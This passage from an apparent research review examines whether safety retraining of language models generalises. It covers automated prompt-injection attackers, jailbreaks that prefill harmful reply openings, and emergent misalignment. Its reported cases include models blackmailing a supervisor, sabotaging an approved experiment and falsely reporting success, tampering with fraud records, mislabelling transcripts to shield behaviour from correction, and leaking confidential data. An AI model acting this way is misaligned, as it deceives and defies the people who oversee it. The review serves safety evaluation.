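| TAP | 99.8% to 53.6% | 100% to 94.6% | 0.12 |
| Actor Critic | 66.2% to 40.8% | 96.8% to 59.6% | 1.0 |
| Beam Search | 74.8% to 4.2% | 98.6% to 0% | 1.1 |

TAP (Tree of Attacks with Pruning) has a language model write variations of an injection, discards the weak ones, and builds on the best. Actor Critic also produces ordinary language, while Beam Search adds random-looking text.

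The improvement carried over fully to the calendar against Actor Critic and Beam Search, but hardly at all against TAP. Since a real attacker can choose the method that works best, the calendar was almost as exposed as before. TAP also found its best calendar injection sooner, after 2,160 queries to the new model compared with 4,320 to the old one. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they would have overestimated the model's resistance if they had tested only the saved prompts.

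Beam Search's 0% success rate may also understate the model's vulnerability. When the researchers tested other defences on Gemini 2.0, they compared attacks adapted to each defence with attacks prepared against the undefended model. The adapted attack did worse in 8 of 24 comparisons. They suspect that a defended model can give a search program too little useful feedback to find a working attack, even when one exists. Evaluators should therefore run both kinds of attack and report the higher success rate.

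The comparison has no control for the many other differences between Gemini 2.0 and 2.5. The researchers think 2.5's greater ability partly explains the smaller gains against attacks in ordinary language, because a model that follows instructions better may also follow an attacker's instructions better. The training could therefore have achieved more than the table suggests. But the programs used in the test also helped produce the training attacks, so the calendar scenario tested a new tool but not a new kind of attack. The researchers call any protection against unknown attacks "unquantifiable".

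The researchers recommend combining training with other safeguards. In the calendar scenario, a warning placed after the untrusted text, telling the model not to reveal private information, cut TAP's success rate to 10.8% on Gemini 2.0 and 6.2% on Gemini 2.5. The warning reduced it far more than retraining did. But the warning could also stop a user from deliberately sharing such information, and the researchers think it may work less well against multi-step attacks.

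### Training an attacker and defenders together

Google's programs don't get better at finding attacks from one model to the next, but OpenAI trained an attacker that does. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model that learns to find prompt injections through self-play, training at the same time as the models it attacks.

Each round starts with a task for the defending model, such as searching the web, and a place where an outsider could plausibly insert text. GPT-Red receives a goal, such as stealing data. It tests drafts on the defender, observes the responses, and submits a final attack. Automatic checks reject attacks that alter anything a real outsider couldn't reach. GPT-Red receives a reward if the final attack works, and the defender receives one if it resists and still finishes the user's task. (If the defender didn't have to finish the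 task, it could do well by abandoning any task that looked suspicious.) Reinforcement learning then updates both models.

In smaller experiments, OpenAI trained defenders against three kinds of attacker: a fixed model, a fixed model that could test its drafts first, and an attacker that trained alongside the defender. On held-out tests, defenders trained against the third kind were the most resistant and improved the fastest. This is the most direct evidence in these studies that repeated rounds help, because the comparison changed the attacker but kept the aim of the training the same.

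The attacker's success rate went up and down during training. Each time the attacker found an approach that worked, the defender learned to resist it, and the attacker moved on to another. The attacker mostly kept what it had learned, since later versions were almost always better than earlier ones at breaking every version of the defender.

More rounds didn't guarantee more varied attacks, though. In early runs with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks, so OpenAI ran it against many defenders with different strengths. In one demonstration, an attacker trained against nine fixed models, and the attacks it found for one model didn't always work on the others. It had learned to look for each model's particular weaknesses.

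The full version of GPT-Red used about as much computing power as the reinforcement learning of OpenAI's recent GPT-5 models. OpenAI then included GPT-Red's attacks in GPT-5.6's training.

### What the GPT-5.6 results can show

OpenAI kept several kinds of test out of GPT-5.6's training. It ranked some of GPT-Red's attacks by how often they succeeded, trained on the weaker half, and tested on the stronger half. (A later section discusses rules for reserving hard probes.) It also held out one dataset from each broad type of task and the whole domain of agentic coding, where a model works on software projects with files and tools.

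| Test of GPT-5.6 | Source of the attacks | Could the attacker adapt to GPT-5.6? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger attacks, held-out datasets and agentic coding | GPT-Red | No | Resisted more than 50%, and up to 89% |
| Held-out attack exercise | GPT-Red | Yes | Under 4% of attacks succeeded |
| Indirect Prompt Injection Challenge 2025 | People | No | Resisted all of them, after a check of one grading error |

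The attacks in the first row are difficult, and OpenAI selected many of them because they had worked before, so users would meet successful attacks much less often. Some of the tests also contain labelling errors or ambiguous cases, which can keep any model from a perfect score. Even so, a large share of the attacks in some held-out sets worked.

These tests also hold out different things. The stronger and weaker halves came from the same attacker and may share many strategies, so this test measures resistance to harder attacks rather than to new kinds of attack. The coding domain is further from what GPT-5.6 trained on, since it had seen no attacks there in training, but GPT-Red had practised in it.

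The exercise with a success rate below 4% looks the most impressive because GPT-Red could query the model and revise its attacks, but GPT-5.6 had already trained on GPT-Red's attacks, while GPT-Red had never trained against GPT-5.6. GPT-Red started as a copy of GPT-5.5 and trained against models up to and including GPT-5.5. The low rate could mean that GPT-5.6 resists injections in general, or that it has learned to resist the kinds of attack GPT-Red tends to produce. GPT-Red could revise individual attacks during the exercise, but it couldn't learn new kinds of attack from a long series of attempts on GPT-5.6, as it had with the older models.

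The same exercise showed steady improvement across releases from GPT-5.3 onwards. That doesn't remove the problem, because OpenAI had been training its models on attacks from earlier versions of GPT-Red since GPT-5.2.

This objection doesn't apply to the human-written attacks, because GPT-Red did not help write them. GPT-5.6 resisted every attack in the 2025 challenge set. It also did better than GPT-5.1 on Tensor Trust, a set of attacks from an online game, though these were direct injections, in which the user tries to override the developer's instructions.

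However, these attacks were static, and Gemini's results show how misleading tests with static attacks can be. They were also weaker than GPT-Red's. When Wallace and colleagues compared attackers on scenarios from the challenge, with GPT-5.1 as the target, people did about as well as GPT-5.5 writing a single attack without testing it. GPT-Red did much better than either.

None of these results comes from an attacker that was both independent of GPT-5.6's training and able to adapt to it. Researchers could fill that gap by training a new attacker directly against GPT-5.6, preferably starting from another developer's model, with GPT-Red's computing budget. So far, the evidence supports a large improvement against known attacks and some improvement in new settings, but there is little evidence about how well GPT-5.6 would resist a new and determined attacker.

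### More successful attacks without more resistance

In *PIPETTE*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether the most successful attacker supplies the best training data. They used two existing attackers, RL-Hammer and PISmith, which both learn by reinforcement learning. Each attacked small open models on 560 pairs of a user's task and an attacker's goal. The researchers saved every successful injection and used the collections to retrain the models.

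The researchers tested the retrained models on 40 pairs from a different benchmark, with three attack methods that the training hadn't used. One method was fixed, and the other two could adapt over about 250 attempts per pair. For each model, they reported the highest of the three success rates.

On Qwen3-4B, PISmith succeeded on 68.75% of the training pairs and supplied 7,132 injections, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and supplied 4,282. Yet after reinforcement learning on PISmith's attacks, unseen attacks succeeded on 47.5% of the test pairs, compared with 27.5% after training on RL-Hammer's. With supervised fine-tuning, PISmith's data gave the better result, 12.5% compared with 15%. On a second model, Llama-8B, PISmith's data gave the worse result with both training methods.

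These differences are uncertain because the test had only 40 pairs. Each pair is worth 2.5 points, and three of the four differences amount to one or two pairs. The largest gap, 19 pairs against 11, is 20 points, plus or minus about 21 if the results are treated as two separate samples. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that a more successful attacker produces worse training data, but it gives reason to doubt that a higher success rate and a larger collection are enough to produce better data.

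Supervised fine-tuning seemed to give more resistance than reinforcement learning, but it also damaged the models more. Llama-8B completed 40% of ordinary tasks before retraining, about 16% after supervised fine-tuning, and 26% to 30% after reinforcement learning. A model that can't finish the user's task may also be less able to carry out an attacker's, so some of the apparent resistance could come from lost ability.

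He and colleagues suggest that the attackers kept reusing the same strategies. An attacker earns the same reward for reusing a strategy as for inventing one. Once a strategy works, such as pretending that the user's task is already finished, the attacker can use it on hundreds of other tasks. The designers of both attackers had tried to encourage variety, but they measured it in the text rather than in how the attack worked, so an attacker could satisfy the measures by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant sentences.

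To check this, the researchers scored from 0 to 1 how well the strategies collected so far explained attacks from the unseen fixed method. RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.20 on Qwen3-4B and 0.35 on Llama-8B. PISmith's score stopped improving, or declined, after the first two measurements. Both attackers kept collecting successful injections, but these seem to have added few strategies that would prepare a model for the unseen attacks.

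### Paying the attacker for new strategies

He and colleagues then built an attacker, PIPETTE-Red, that earns extra reward for finding something new. When an injection succeeds, a language model describes how it redirected the agent, leaving out details such as names and account numbers. A mathematical method called sparse dictionary learning reduces these descriptions to 32 basic strategies. Another language model then grades how fully the known strategies explain each new attack. The extra reward is:

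coverage reward = success × (1 − share explained by known strategies)

Here success is 1 if the attack works and 0 if it doesn't. A successful attack earns no bonus if known strategies explain it completely, and a bonus of 0.75 if they explain a quarter of it. A failed attack earns nothing, however original it is, so the attacker can't gain reward by writing nonsense. The list of known strategies is rebuilt every 25 training steps and keeps the old ones, so the attacker can't collect the bonus again by returning to an earlier trick.

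The table compares the three attackers by the share of training pairs each one broke and by how often unseen attacks succeeded after retraining.

| | RL-Hammer | PISmith | PIPETTE-Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B: training pairs broken | 33.4% | 68.8% | 70.5% |
| Unseen attacks after reinforcement learning | 27.5% | 47.5% | 20% |
| Unseen attacks after supervised fine-tuning | 15% | 12.5% | 2.5% |
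| Llama-8B: training pairs broken | 25.2% | 27.3% | 41.1% |
| Unseen attacks after reinforcement learning | 25% | 27.5% | 10% |
| Unseen attacks after supervised fine-tuning | 15% | 20% | 5% |

PIPETTE-Red's data gave the best result in all four settings, and its strategies explained more of the unseen fixed attacks, with scores of about 0.60 and 0.77. This fits the idea that variety caused the improvement, but PIPETTE-Red also collected the most injections and chose its tasks and attempts differently. On Qwen3-4B, it collected only about 16% more injections than PISmith, so quantity alone seems unlikely to explain the fall from 47.5% to 20%. He and colleagues don't claim to have isolated the cause, and they haven't checked the grading model against human judgements.

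The complete PIPETTE system adds a training method meant to preserve the model's usefulness. The method rewards the model for checking whether outside text contains instructions and whether each planned action serves the user's request. It also gives feedback on individual words and actions, not just a pass or fail for the whole task. After this training, Qwen3-4B completed 65% of ordinary tasks, compared with 62% before retraining.

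On a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, PIPETTE and SecOPD, another training-based defence, both had an average attack success rate of about 0.5% against fixed attacks. Under the stronger of the two adaptive attacks, the rate was 30% for SecOPD and 5% for PIPETTE, compared with 70% for the undefended model.

These adaptive rates come from the same 40 test pairs, which the researchers chose because fixed attacks had already succeeded on them against the undefended Qwen3-4B. The rates are therefore from a stress test and don't estimate how often attacks would succeed across all tasks. The adaptive attacks also used a small attacker model, and attacks with a stronger model or a bigger budget might succeed more often.

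PIPETTE ran only one round. Its attacker always faced the original model, so it couldn't find weaknesses that appear only after retraining. A second round might also be hard to start, because an attacker that almost never succeeds has little to learn from. PIPETTE therefore supports collecting varied attacks within a round, while OpenAI's self-play experiments support repeating the rounds.

### What variety adds

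A hypothetical example shows why the number and variety of attacks used in retraining have different effects. Suppose ten strategies work against a model. A developer collects 10,000 successful attacks that all use the same strategy, and retraining blocks it completely. All 10,000 attacks now fail when replayed. But an attacker who tries the ten strategies in random order will find one that works after 1.1 attempts on average, up from one before retraining.

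If the developer instead collects 100 attacks for each of eight strategies, and that is enough to block those strategies, the attacker needs 3.7 attempts on average. This second collection is less than a tenth of the size of the first and gives much more protection. But two strategies still work, so a persistent attacker will get through. Ziegler and colleagues saw roughly the same pattern, in which failures took longer to find but did not run out.

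Real attack strategies overlap, so blocking one can weaken others. Repeated examples of the same strategy can also help, because a model may need many of them to learn to resist it in different wordings. Ziegler's classifier became harder to break even after the round that only added GPT-3's rewordings. But once the model reliably resists a strategy, further examples of it mostly just make the replay set larger.

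Training across varied settings doesn't replace training against varied attack strategies. Google trained Gemini 2.5 on a wide range of tools and conversations, and TAP still succeeded 94.6% of the time on the calendar. A developer planning another round should therefore count the distinct strategies among the findings as well as the findings themselves. If only the number of findings is growing, a different attacker or a reward for new strategies is likely to help more than another thousand successes using the same strategies.

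## Why would a fix hold on probed cases and fail on nearby ones?

Training on honeypots nearly ended Sonnet 4's misbehaviour on other honeypots but didn't improve its score on a broader audit. Gemini 2.5 learned to resist several kinds of prompt injection, but TAP attacks involving the calendar still succeeded against it. Researchers have proposed several mechanisms that could explain such gaps. They call for different remedies, and each would produce a different pattern of results when the model is probed again, so a developer can often narrow down the cause.

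### A cue shared by the training cases

Suppose that in all 30 retraining scenarios for the coding assistant, the message "file not found" appears soon after the mistake. The assistant can then satisfy the training by confessing whenever that message appears. If it learns this rule, it will pass new probes that contain the message and fail probes in which the mistake produces no message. It will probably also confess to deleting a file when the user has only mistyped the file's name.

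Luz de Araujo and Roth (2023), in *Cross-functional Analysis of Generalisation in Behavioural Learning*, measured how far training on test cases carries over. They trained BERT, an early language model, to judge whether a text is positive or negative, decide whether two questions mean the same thing, and find an answer in a passage. Each task had a suite of test cases sorted into functions, such as giving the same verdict when a person's name changes, and into broader classes, such as negation or fairness. The cases also differed in type, as some had a fixed right answer, while others checked that the model's prediction stayed the same, or moved in a certain direction, after an edit to the text.

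The researchers withheld one function at a time from training, then one class at a time, then one type of test. The table shows scores for a model trained first on ordinary examples of the task and then on a mixture of ordinary examples and test cases. Each score is the harmonic mean of the pass rate on the suite and the result on the task's ordinary test, so it is low if either is low.

| Task | Before training on the suite | New cases of trained functions | Withheld function | Withheld class | Withheld test type |
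|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive or negative | 72.9 | 93.9 | 90.0 | 80.4 | 71.9 |
| Same meaning | 74.7 | 94.3 | 79.2 | 75.9 | 75.3 |
| Finding answers | 67.6 | 89.8 | 68.2 | 63.5 | 62.9 |

All three models improved by about 20 points on the functions they had trained on. Roughly four-fifths of that gain carried over to a withheld function in the first task, less than a quarter in the second, and almost none in the third. When the researchers withheld a whole class, the answer-finding model performed worse than it had before training on the suite.

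Two functions in the second task show how a model can come to rely on a surface cue. "Is Natalie dating Sophia?" means the same as "Is Sophia dating Natalie?", but "Is Matthew lying to Nicole?" doesn't mean the same as "Is Nicole lying to Matthew?" A model trained on only one of these functions can learn to give the same verdict on every pair with swapped names, which is wrong for the other function. Withholding both functions from training can give better results than withholding one, because the model never learns this rule. A fix can therefore make a model worse on nearby cases without changing its results on more distant ones.

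Mixing ordinary examples into the retraining did the most to limit the damage. Retraining on test cases alone cut the answer-finding model's exact-match score on the ordinary test from 84.6% to 3.8%, while retraining on the mixture left it at 83.4%. On some inputs, the model retrained only on test cases had learned to answer with the first word of the passage or a full stop, which passed tests that only required the answer to stay the same.

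The researchers also tried seven techniques meant to improve generalisation. One of them, Fish, favours changes to the model that help with several functions at once. When training used only test cases, Fish raised the average score across tasks and distances from 56.2 to 78.4, but the plain mixture reached 78.8. The mixture with more dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, scored highest at 79.2. Every combination still scored higher on trained functions than on withheld ones.

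Current chatbots are far larger than BERT but also pick up accidental cues. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) traced odd behaviour in the open model Tülu 3 to its published training data. One dataset was meant to make the model less willing to accept false premises. In about 250 of its examples, the response rejected the premise of a question such as "When did James Watt invent the airplane?" The trained model also rejected true premises in questions with the same format, denying, for example, that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod.

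Murray and colleagues confirmed the cause by training further models with different amounts of these data. Removing the examples, or adding similar questions with true premises, reduced the false denials. All the models correctly rejected false premises more than 90% of the time, so a developer who probed only with false premises would have concluded that the fix worked. Rewording the probes might not have helped either, because paraphrases can leave the cue in place. When the researchers tested several unintended behaviours with 20 variations of each prompt, the failure rate dropped only slightly.

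Models don't always learn a shortcut from a cue that their training examples share, though. Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, built misleading patterns into 10% or 90% of the training data for several artificial tasks. Models often, but not always, did worse when more of the data contained these patterns, and none of the three training methods compared was consistently best. A developer who finds a cue in the training data therefore has to test whether the model uses it before concluding that the fix is shallow.

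### Settings that the retraining left out

A model may also learn the intended lesson in one setting and keep its older habits elsewhere. If so, testers should find failures about as often as before in settings that the safety training didn't cover. Changing the older habits should make failures less common in those settings too, even if the new data don't cover them.

Kutasov and colleagues think Claude 4 models resorted to blackmail mainly because they treated the office scenario as the opening of a dramatic story and continued it as an AI character would in much science fiction. They also considered whether safety training had accidentally rewarded such behaviour or training for other abilities had encouraged it.

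In a test scenario about sabotaging cancer research, Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more often when the AI had another, randomly chosen name than when it was called Claude. Its safety training seems to have been partly tied to a character called Claude, and the model behaved worse as it moved away from that character. It still misbehaved quite often when called Claude, so the name explains only part of the failure.

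The improvement from invented stories about well-behaved AIs also fits this account. Alignment kept improving during reinforcement learning, though only on tasks chosen to reward harmless behaviour. If later training had been encouraging the blackmail, more of that training should have made alignment worse.

### Good behaviour in chat, bad behaviour in agentic tasks

A model can also learn to misbehave during training, and later safety training may remove that behaviour only in the kind of conversation that the safety data cover.

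Anthropic found this pattern in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, 2025), which *Conditional misalignment* summarises. The models learned to cheat on tasks during reinforcement learning and became misaligned more generally. Anthropic then gave them safety training on chat-like prompts. Misalignment fell to zero on chat-like evaluations, but up to 70% of it remained on some agentic ones. In the worst case, the training reduced misalignment by 100% in chat and about 30% in agentic tasks, a carry-over ratio of 0.3.

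*Conditional misalignment* tested the same idea under simpler conditions. Training GPT-4o to put security flaws into code makes it misbehave on unrelated subjects too, an effect known as emergent misalignment. Further training on 10,000 ordinary conversations that showed helpful and harmless behaviour, meant to repair such a model, almost eliminated misaligned answers to a standard set of questions. When a system prompt told the model to format its answers as Python strings, as in a coding task, misaligned answers were about ten times as common as without that prompt, but still made up only 0.41% of answers.

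That repair was nearly complete, so it hardly supports the view that chat training leaves most misbehaviour intact elsewhere. The gap was much larger when the researchers mixed both kinds of data in one training set. With 20% insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of the standard questions, but the coding prompt raised the rate to 22.3%. A developer often can't tell which situation applies, because training sets for released models combine material from many teams and suppliers and may contain bad examples that nobody noticed.

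Anthropic got better results by preventing the misalignment during the original training. In inoculation prompting, the training prompts say that the unwanted behaviour is acceptable, so that the model is less likely to learn that it is the kind of AI that breaks rules. Anthropic reported that this reduced emergent misalignment by 75% to 90%. But the inoculation prompt can become a cue for misaligned behaviour. *Conditional misalignment* trained GPT-4.1 to give wrong answers to trivia questions under a prompt that asked for them. When the same prompt preceded unrelated questions, 21.6% of answers were misaligned after training on another model's responses, and 11.6% after training on GPT-4.1's own.

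### A changed opening

Another mechanism concerns where in a response the training takes effect. A model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on those before it. The chance of a harmful reply is therefore:

P(harmful reply) = P(harmful opening) × P(harmful continuation, given that opening)

Suppose the two chances on the right are 60% and 90%, so 54% of replies are harmful. Training could cut this to 0.9% just by lowering the chance of a harmful opening from 60% to 1%. If something then makes a reply open harmfully, the model will still continue harmfully 90% of the time.

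Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found that safety training in Llama 2 and Gemma worked largely by changing the first few tokens of a reply. They compared the probabilities that the models assigned to each token of a harmful answer before and after safety training, and most of the difference was in the first few tokens. The safety-trained Llama 2 began 96.1% of its replies to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". When the researchers started the reply with "I apologize, but I cannot", even the version of Llama 2 without safety training gave harmful answers only 2.1% of the time, down from 68.6%.

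Qi and colleagues explain why safety training might change little beyond the opening of a response. People who write example responses don't begin a bomb recipe and then refuse halfway through. In reinforcement learning, a model that has learned to open with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening, so there are few harmful continuations to penalise. *Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability* (2025) adds that developers usually penalise a model for moving far from its earlier version, which favours changing as few tokens as possible.

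Researchers can test this explanation by probing the model again with the first words of a bad reply already supplied. Given the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the safety-trained Llama 2 produced harmful content 42.1% of the time, and given 40 tokens, it did so 57% of the time. Qi and colleagues then trained it on 256 examples that start a harmful answer and then switch to a refusal, mixed with ordinary requests to keep the model useful.

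| Attack on Llama 2 | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| First 5 tokens of a harmful answer supplied | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| First 40 tokens supplied | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Altered sampling settings | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| Computer-generated text added to the request | 36.5% | 18.4% |

The new examples resembled only the attacks in the first two rows, yet the model also became more resistant to the other two. This is good evidence that the attacks exploited the same weakness. Attacks that added text still worked half as often as before, so the shallow opening was probably not the model's only weakness.

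More recent work mostly confirms that refusals are shallow. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* found that over 20% of responses to harmful requests had the same opening, compared with about 1% for ordinary requests. Its experiments suggest that training on a fixed refusal resembles learning to produce one sentence whatever the request, which is easy to learn and may be easy to overwrite. To avoid this, *ShallowDefend* (2026) has the model assess the conversation and commit to a decision before it replies. The effect of the training then spread across the assessment instead of concentrating in the first tokens.

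*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) qualifies this account by showing that while a model is writing a harmful answer, its internal activity can still contain a strong signal that the content is unsafe. The researchers could bring out this signal by taking the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn and inserting it partway through the answer. This triggered stronger refusals than checking the request alone. So the signal can last through the whole response, even if the model's tendency to act on it doesn't.

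This mechanism explains failed refusals better than it explains the coding assistant's failure. A refusal normally comes at the start of a reply, whereas the assistant hides its mistake in a closing message after a long series of actions. Training could still have a shallow effect on that message, for instance by changing how it begins, but these experiments don't test that.

### Narrow training can also spread

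Models sometimes learn a broader lesson than the data requires, as in emergent misalignment. Training on the insecure code made GPT-4o praise Nazis, lie about facts and give dangerous medical advice, although none of that was in the training data. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), researchers have found the effect across model families and sizes, even when training adjusted only a very small added component. Good behaviour can also spread, as it did with the advice data for Sonnet 4.

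Training GPT-4o on insecure code also had an effect specific to code-like prompts. Misaligned answers rose from 20% to 65% when the researchers reworded the questions to resemble coding tasks. *Conditional misalignment* suggests that a model fits its training data both by shifting its general tendencies and by learning tendencies tied to particular contexts.

The mix of training data can affect which of these dominates. The same researchers trained GPT-4o on a set of recipes in which the 20% for fish contained poison and the rest were harmless. The model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when a user complained of being bored on a fishing trip. The harmless recipes had trained it to treat fish differently from other topics.

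A developer could create the same separation by accident. If the retraining data show the coding assistant admitting to lost files, but the ordinary examples mixed in include confident reports that omit other errors, the easiest thing for the model to learn is to admit only to lost files. Ordinary data protected BERT from collapse, but the ordinary examples should also show the wanted behaviour wherever the concern could arise.

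A repair can look quick and general partly because of a surface cue. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) questions how robust emergent misalignment is. It reproduced the effect but found that small changes to the training data made a large difference. A few good examples appeared to remove the misalignment almost at once, but differences in response length largely explained this rapid recovery. After the researchers evened out the lengths, they could make the models misaligned and aligned again repeatedly.

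The effects of narrow training also spread unevenly. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used a model's internal activity on questions before narrow training to partly predict which ones it would answer badly afterward. They also varied the training schedule to look for versions that learned the narrow task equally well but stayed better aligned elsewhere, and found no strong examples. They studied harmful training, so their results don't establish that a developer could predict in the same way where a fix will carry over.

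### What probes can and can't tell apart

Many of these explanations lead to tests that need no access to the model's internals.

| Explanation | What re-probing should find | A probe that tests it |
|---|---|---|
| Shared cue | Failures return without the cue, and the trained response appears where it isn't wanted | Remove the cue from a failing scenario and add it to a harmless one |
| Older habits in an untrained setting | The model behaves there much as it did before safety training | Run the same scenario on an earlier version, or change the AI's name |
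| Misbehaviour removed only in chat | Agentic failures rose in earlier training and fell little after the fix | Run matched chat and agentic scenarios on versions from each stage |
| Changed opening | The model continues badly once a reply has begun badly | Supply the first words of a bad reply |

A single comparison rarely identifies the cause of a failure. An assistant that behaves well in chat but badly with tools may have kept older habits with tools, learned to cheat in agentic training, or be using the tool descriptions as a cue. Comparing versions saved at each stage of training can help distinguish the first two explanations. If the agentic failures were already common before the agentic training, that training didn't introduce them. To check for a cue, the developer can add tool descriptions to a chat request that doesn't need them. Outside evaluators often can't run these tests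 because they have only the released model and may not be able to write the start of its replies.

Probes also work poorly when evaluators can't guess what triggers the failure. In an experiment in *Conditional misalignment*, the training data gave GPT-4.1 a hidden Hitler persona, and the researchers used the inoculation prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" to suppress it. With no system prompt, most of the resulting models rarely or never called themselves Hitler. With the inoculation prompt they nearly always did, and some also did under "When roleplaying, be funny!" or even "Never adopt any unexpected characters". An evaluator who didn't know the training data would be very unlikely to try those prompts.

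Searching the training data may be more useful here than examining the model's internals. Murray and colleagues built a tool that starts from a bad response, finds training examples with similar responses, and counts which features their prompts share. Tülu 3 tended to answer formal questions with code, and the tool linked this to words such as "elucidate", 85% of whose uses came from one coding dataset. The method requires the training data, which for most commercial models only the developer has.

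Behaviour alone can't show whether retraining removed an internal feature or only disconnected it from the output, because the model acts the same in both cases until something restores the connection. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) found such a disconnection after training models to comply with harmful requests rather than refuse them. After training on 300 harmful requests with harmful answers, three models complied with most such requests. A simple classifier could still separate harmful from harmless requests using the models' internal activity, scoring above 0.97 in the later layers on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The models still had the information but no longer used it to refuse.

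The same result limits what inspecting a model's internals can prove. A developer who saw only the classifier's score might have concluded that the models were still safe. Similarly, finding a trace of an old fault inside a retrained model doesn't mean that the fault will return. Changing the internal activity and seeing whether the behaviour changes is more informative, as Anthropic did when it suppressed Sonnet 4.5's internal signs of test awareness. But this requires knowing which activity to change, and *An Emergent Mirage* found only limited evidence so far that emergent misalignment has a stable internal signature.

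## What do successive released models show?

The retraining experiments in earlier sections mostly compared a model before and after one planned change, but developers change many things at once between released models. The new model may be larger, have different pre-training data and reinforcement learning tasks, and come with separate filters that block some requests before it answers. If it fails less often than its predecessor, any of these changes could be the reason, and nobody outside the company can train a control copy to check. OpenAI's comparisons of successive GPT models have this weakness.

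Outsiders also rarely know what data a developer trained on. An evaluator may write a scenario to test a related concern without knowing that the training data already contained hundreds of similar scenarios.

A developer's own scores are also inflated if it used the same tests to choose which candidate model to release, because the winner will have scored well partly by luck.

Released models are still worth comparing because they are the models people use, and outsiders can test them with probes the developer did not help choose.

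### Ten minutes and seven hours

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets past a model's safeguards across a range of harmful requests. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, compares two models released six months apart and reports that the later one took 40 times as much effort. The requests concerned biological misuse, one of the areas companies defend most heavily. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about this testing, Davies gives the times as about ten minutes for the earlier model and over seven hours for the later one.

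The testers broke the earlier model in ten minutes with a public attack they already knew, so they were timing only how long it took to apply it. If the later model's developer had only blocked that attack, the testers would have had to look for another, and the time could have risen a great deal without the model becoming much harder to break in other ways.

Search times also vary a lot by chance. If each figure came from a single search with a constant hourly chance of success, a measured ratio of 40 would be compatible with a true ratio anywhere from about 1 to over 1,500. The first search used a ready-made attack, which makes pure chance a less likely explanation, but the exact ratio still deserves little weight.

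AISI doesn't name the two models or say whether the same company made them, so one may not be a successor to the other. This matters because safeguards differ widely between companies, even among models of the same generation. Davies reports that the latest models from different providers took between about 30 minutes and five hours to break.

He attributes the improvement mainly to companies' targeted investment, and much less to models becoming more capable. That investment includes extra training and classifiers, which are separate models that flag harmful exchanges. The 40-fold difference therefore reflects all of the product's defences, and retraining may have contributed only part of it.

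Search times on one model give a rough measure of how far the protection extended. AISI's testers needed about five hours to get help with biological misuse and about ten minutes for other harmful requests, so a long search time for one kind of request doesn't show that others take as long. The gap doesn't necessarily mean the fix was shallow, because a classifier built to recognise dangerous biology wouldn't be expected to stop a request for help with fraud. Davies also gives no earlier time for the other requests, so a carry-over ratio can't be calculated.

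Even in the best-defended area, finding a universal jailbreak took seven hours, less than a full working day, and an attacker can reuse it many times. AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* reports that the institute found a universal jailbreak in every system it tested.

### After the blackmail stopped

Anthropic has reported that Claude Opus 4 blackmailed a supervisor in up to 96% of runs of a simulated office scenario, and that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored zero. The drop, produced by the training described in an earlier section, is far too large to be chance, but it was measured on a scenario that Anthropic published in 2025 and has used as a target ever since.

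A little of the improvement may come from models recognising that they are being tested. Lynch and colleagues cite an experiment in which Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate rose from 0% to about 7% when researchers suppressed its internal signs of recognising an evaluation.

In summer 2026, the same team went looking for other failures in models from six developers. They invented workplace scenarios, ran them with Petri, read the transcripts, and kept revising the scenarios that produced something interesting. They report four kinds of failure:

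- **Interfering with an experiment.** The model works as a research agent at an AI company and objects to an experiment that its team has approved. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the work in 11 of 20 runs. In one, it replaced a key file with zeros and then reported that the run had succeeded. Kimi K2.6 did something covert once. Claude models also interfered, but they told the team.
- **Helping to hide fraud.** The founder of a failing company asks the model to tidy up records that show a $35,000 payment to himself. DeepSeek V4 tampered with the records in all 20 runs, and Grok 4.3 in 19.
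- **Giving a false label.** The model judges whether another model obeyed its instructions, after learning that developers will use "non-compliant" transcripts to train such behaviour away. Several Claude models labelled principled refusals as compliant. GPT-5.5 did so in only 11% of cases.
- **Getting confidential information out.** The model believes that its company is misreporting a safety result. In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 tried to email outside auditors, found that the system blocked it, and then helped a hesitant employee word a post that raised the issue with other companies.

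The table gives the rates for the Claude models. The last column counts only cases where the model itself sent the information out, because the researchers had no reliable way to score coaching.

| Claude model | Openly interfered with the experiment | Altered records to hide fraud | Gave a false label | Leaked information itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 8 of 20 | 2 of 20 | Not reported | 0 of 20 |
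| Opus 4.6 | 13 of 20 | 8 of 20 | 62% | 1 of 20 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 11 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 82% | 1 of 20 |
| Opus 4.7 | 2 of 20 | 3 of 20 | 83% | 3 of 20 |
| Opus 4.8 | 5 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 74% | 0 of 20 |

All five models came out after Haiku 4.5, so a blackmail score of zero doesn't mean that a model will stay within its authority elsewhere. But the table can't show whether the improvement on blackmail carried over, because Lynch and colleagues didn't run the new scenarios on Opus 4. Opus 4.8 altered the fraud records in one of 20 runs. That would be a sign of broad improvement if Opus 4 would have altered them in 16 of 20, but if Opus 4 would also have done so only once, the scenario couldn't have shown any improvement.

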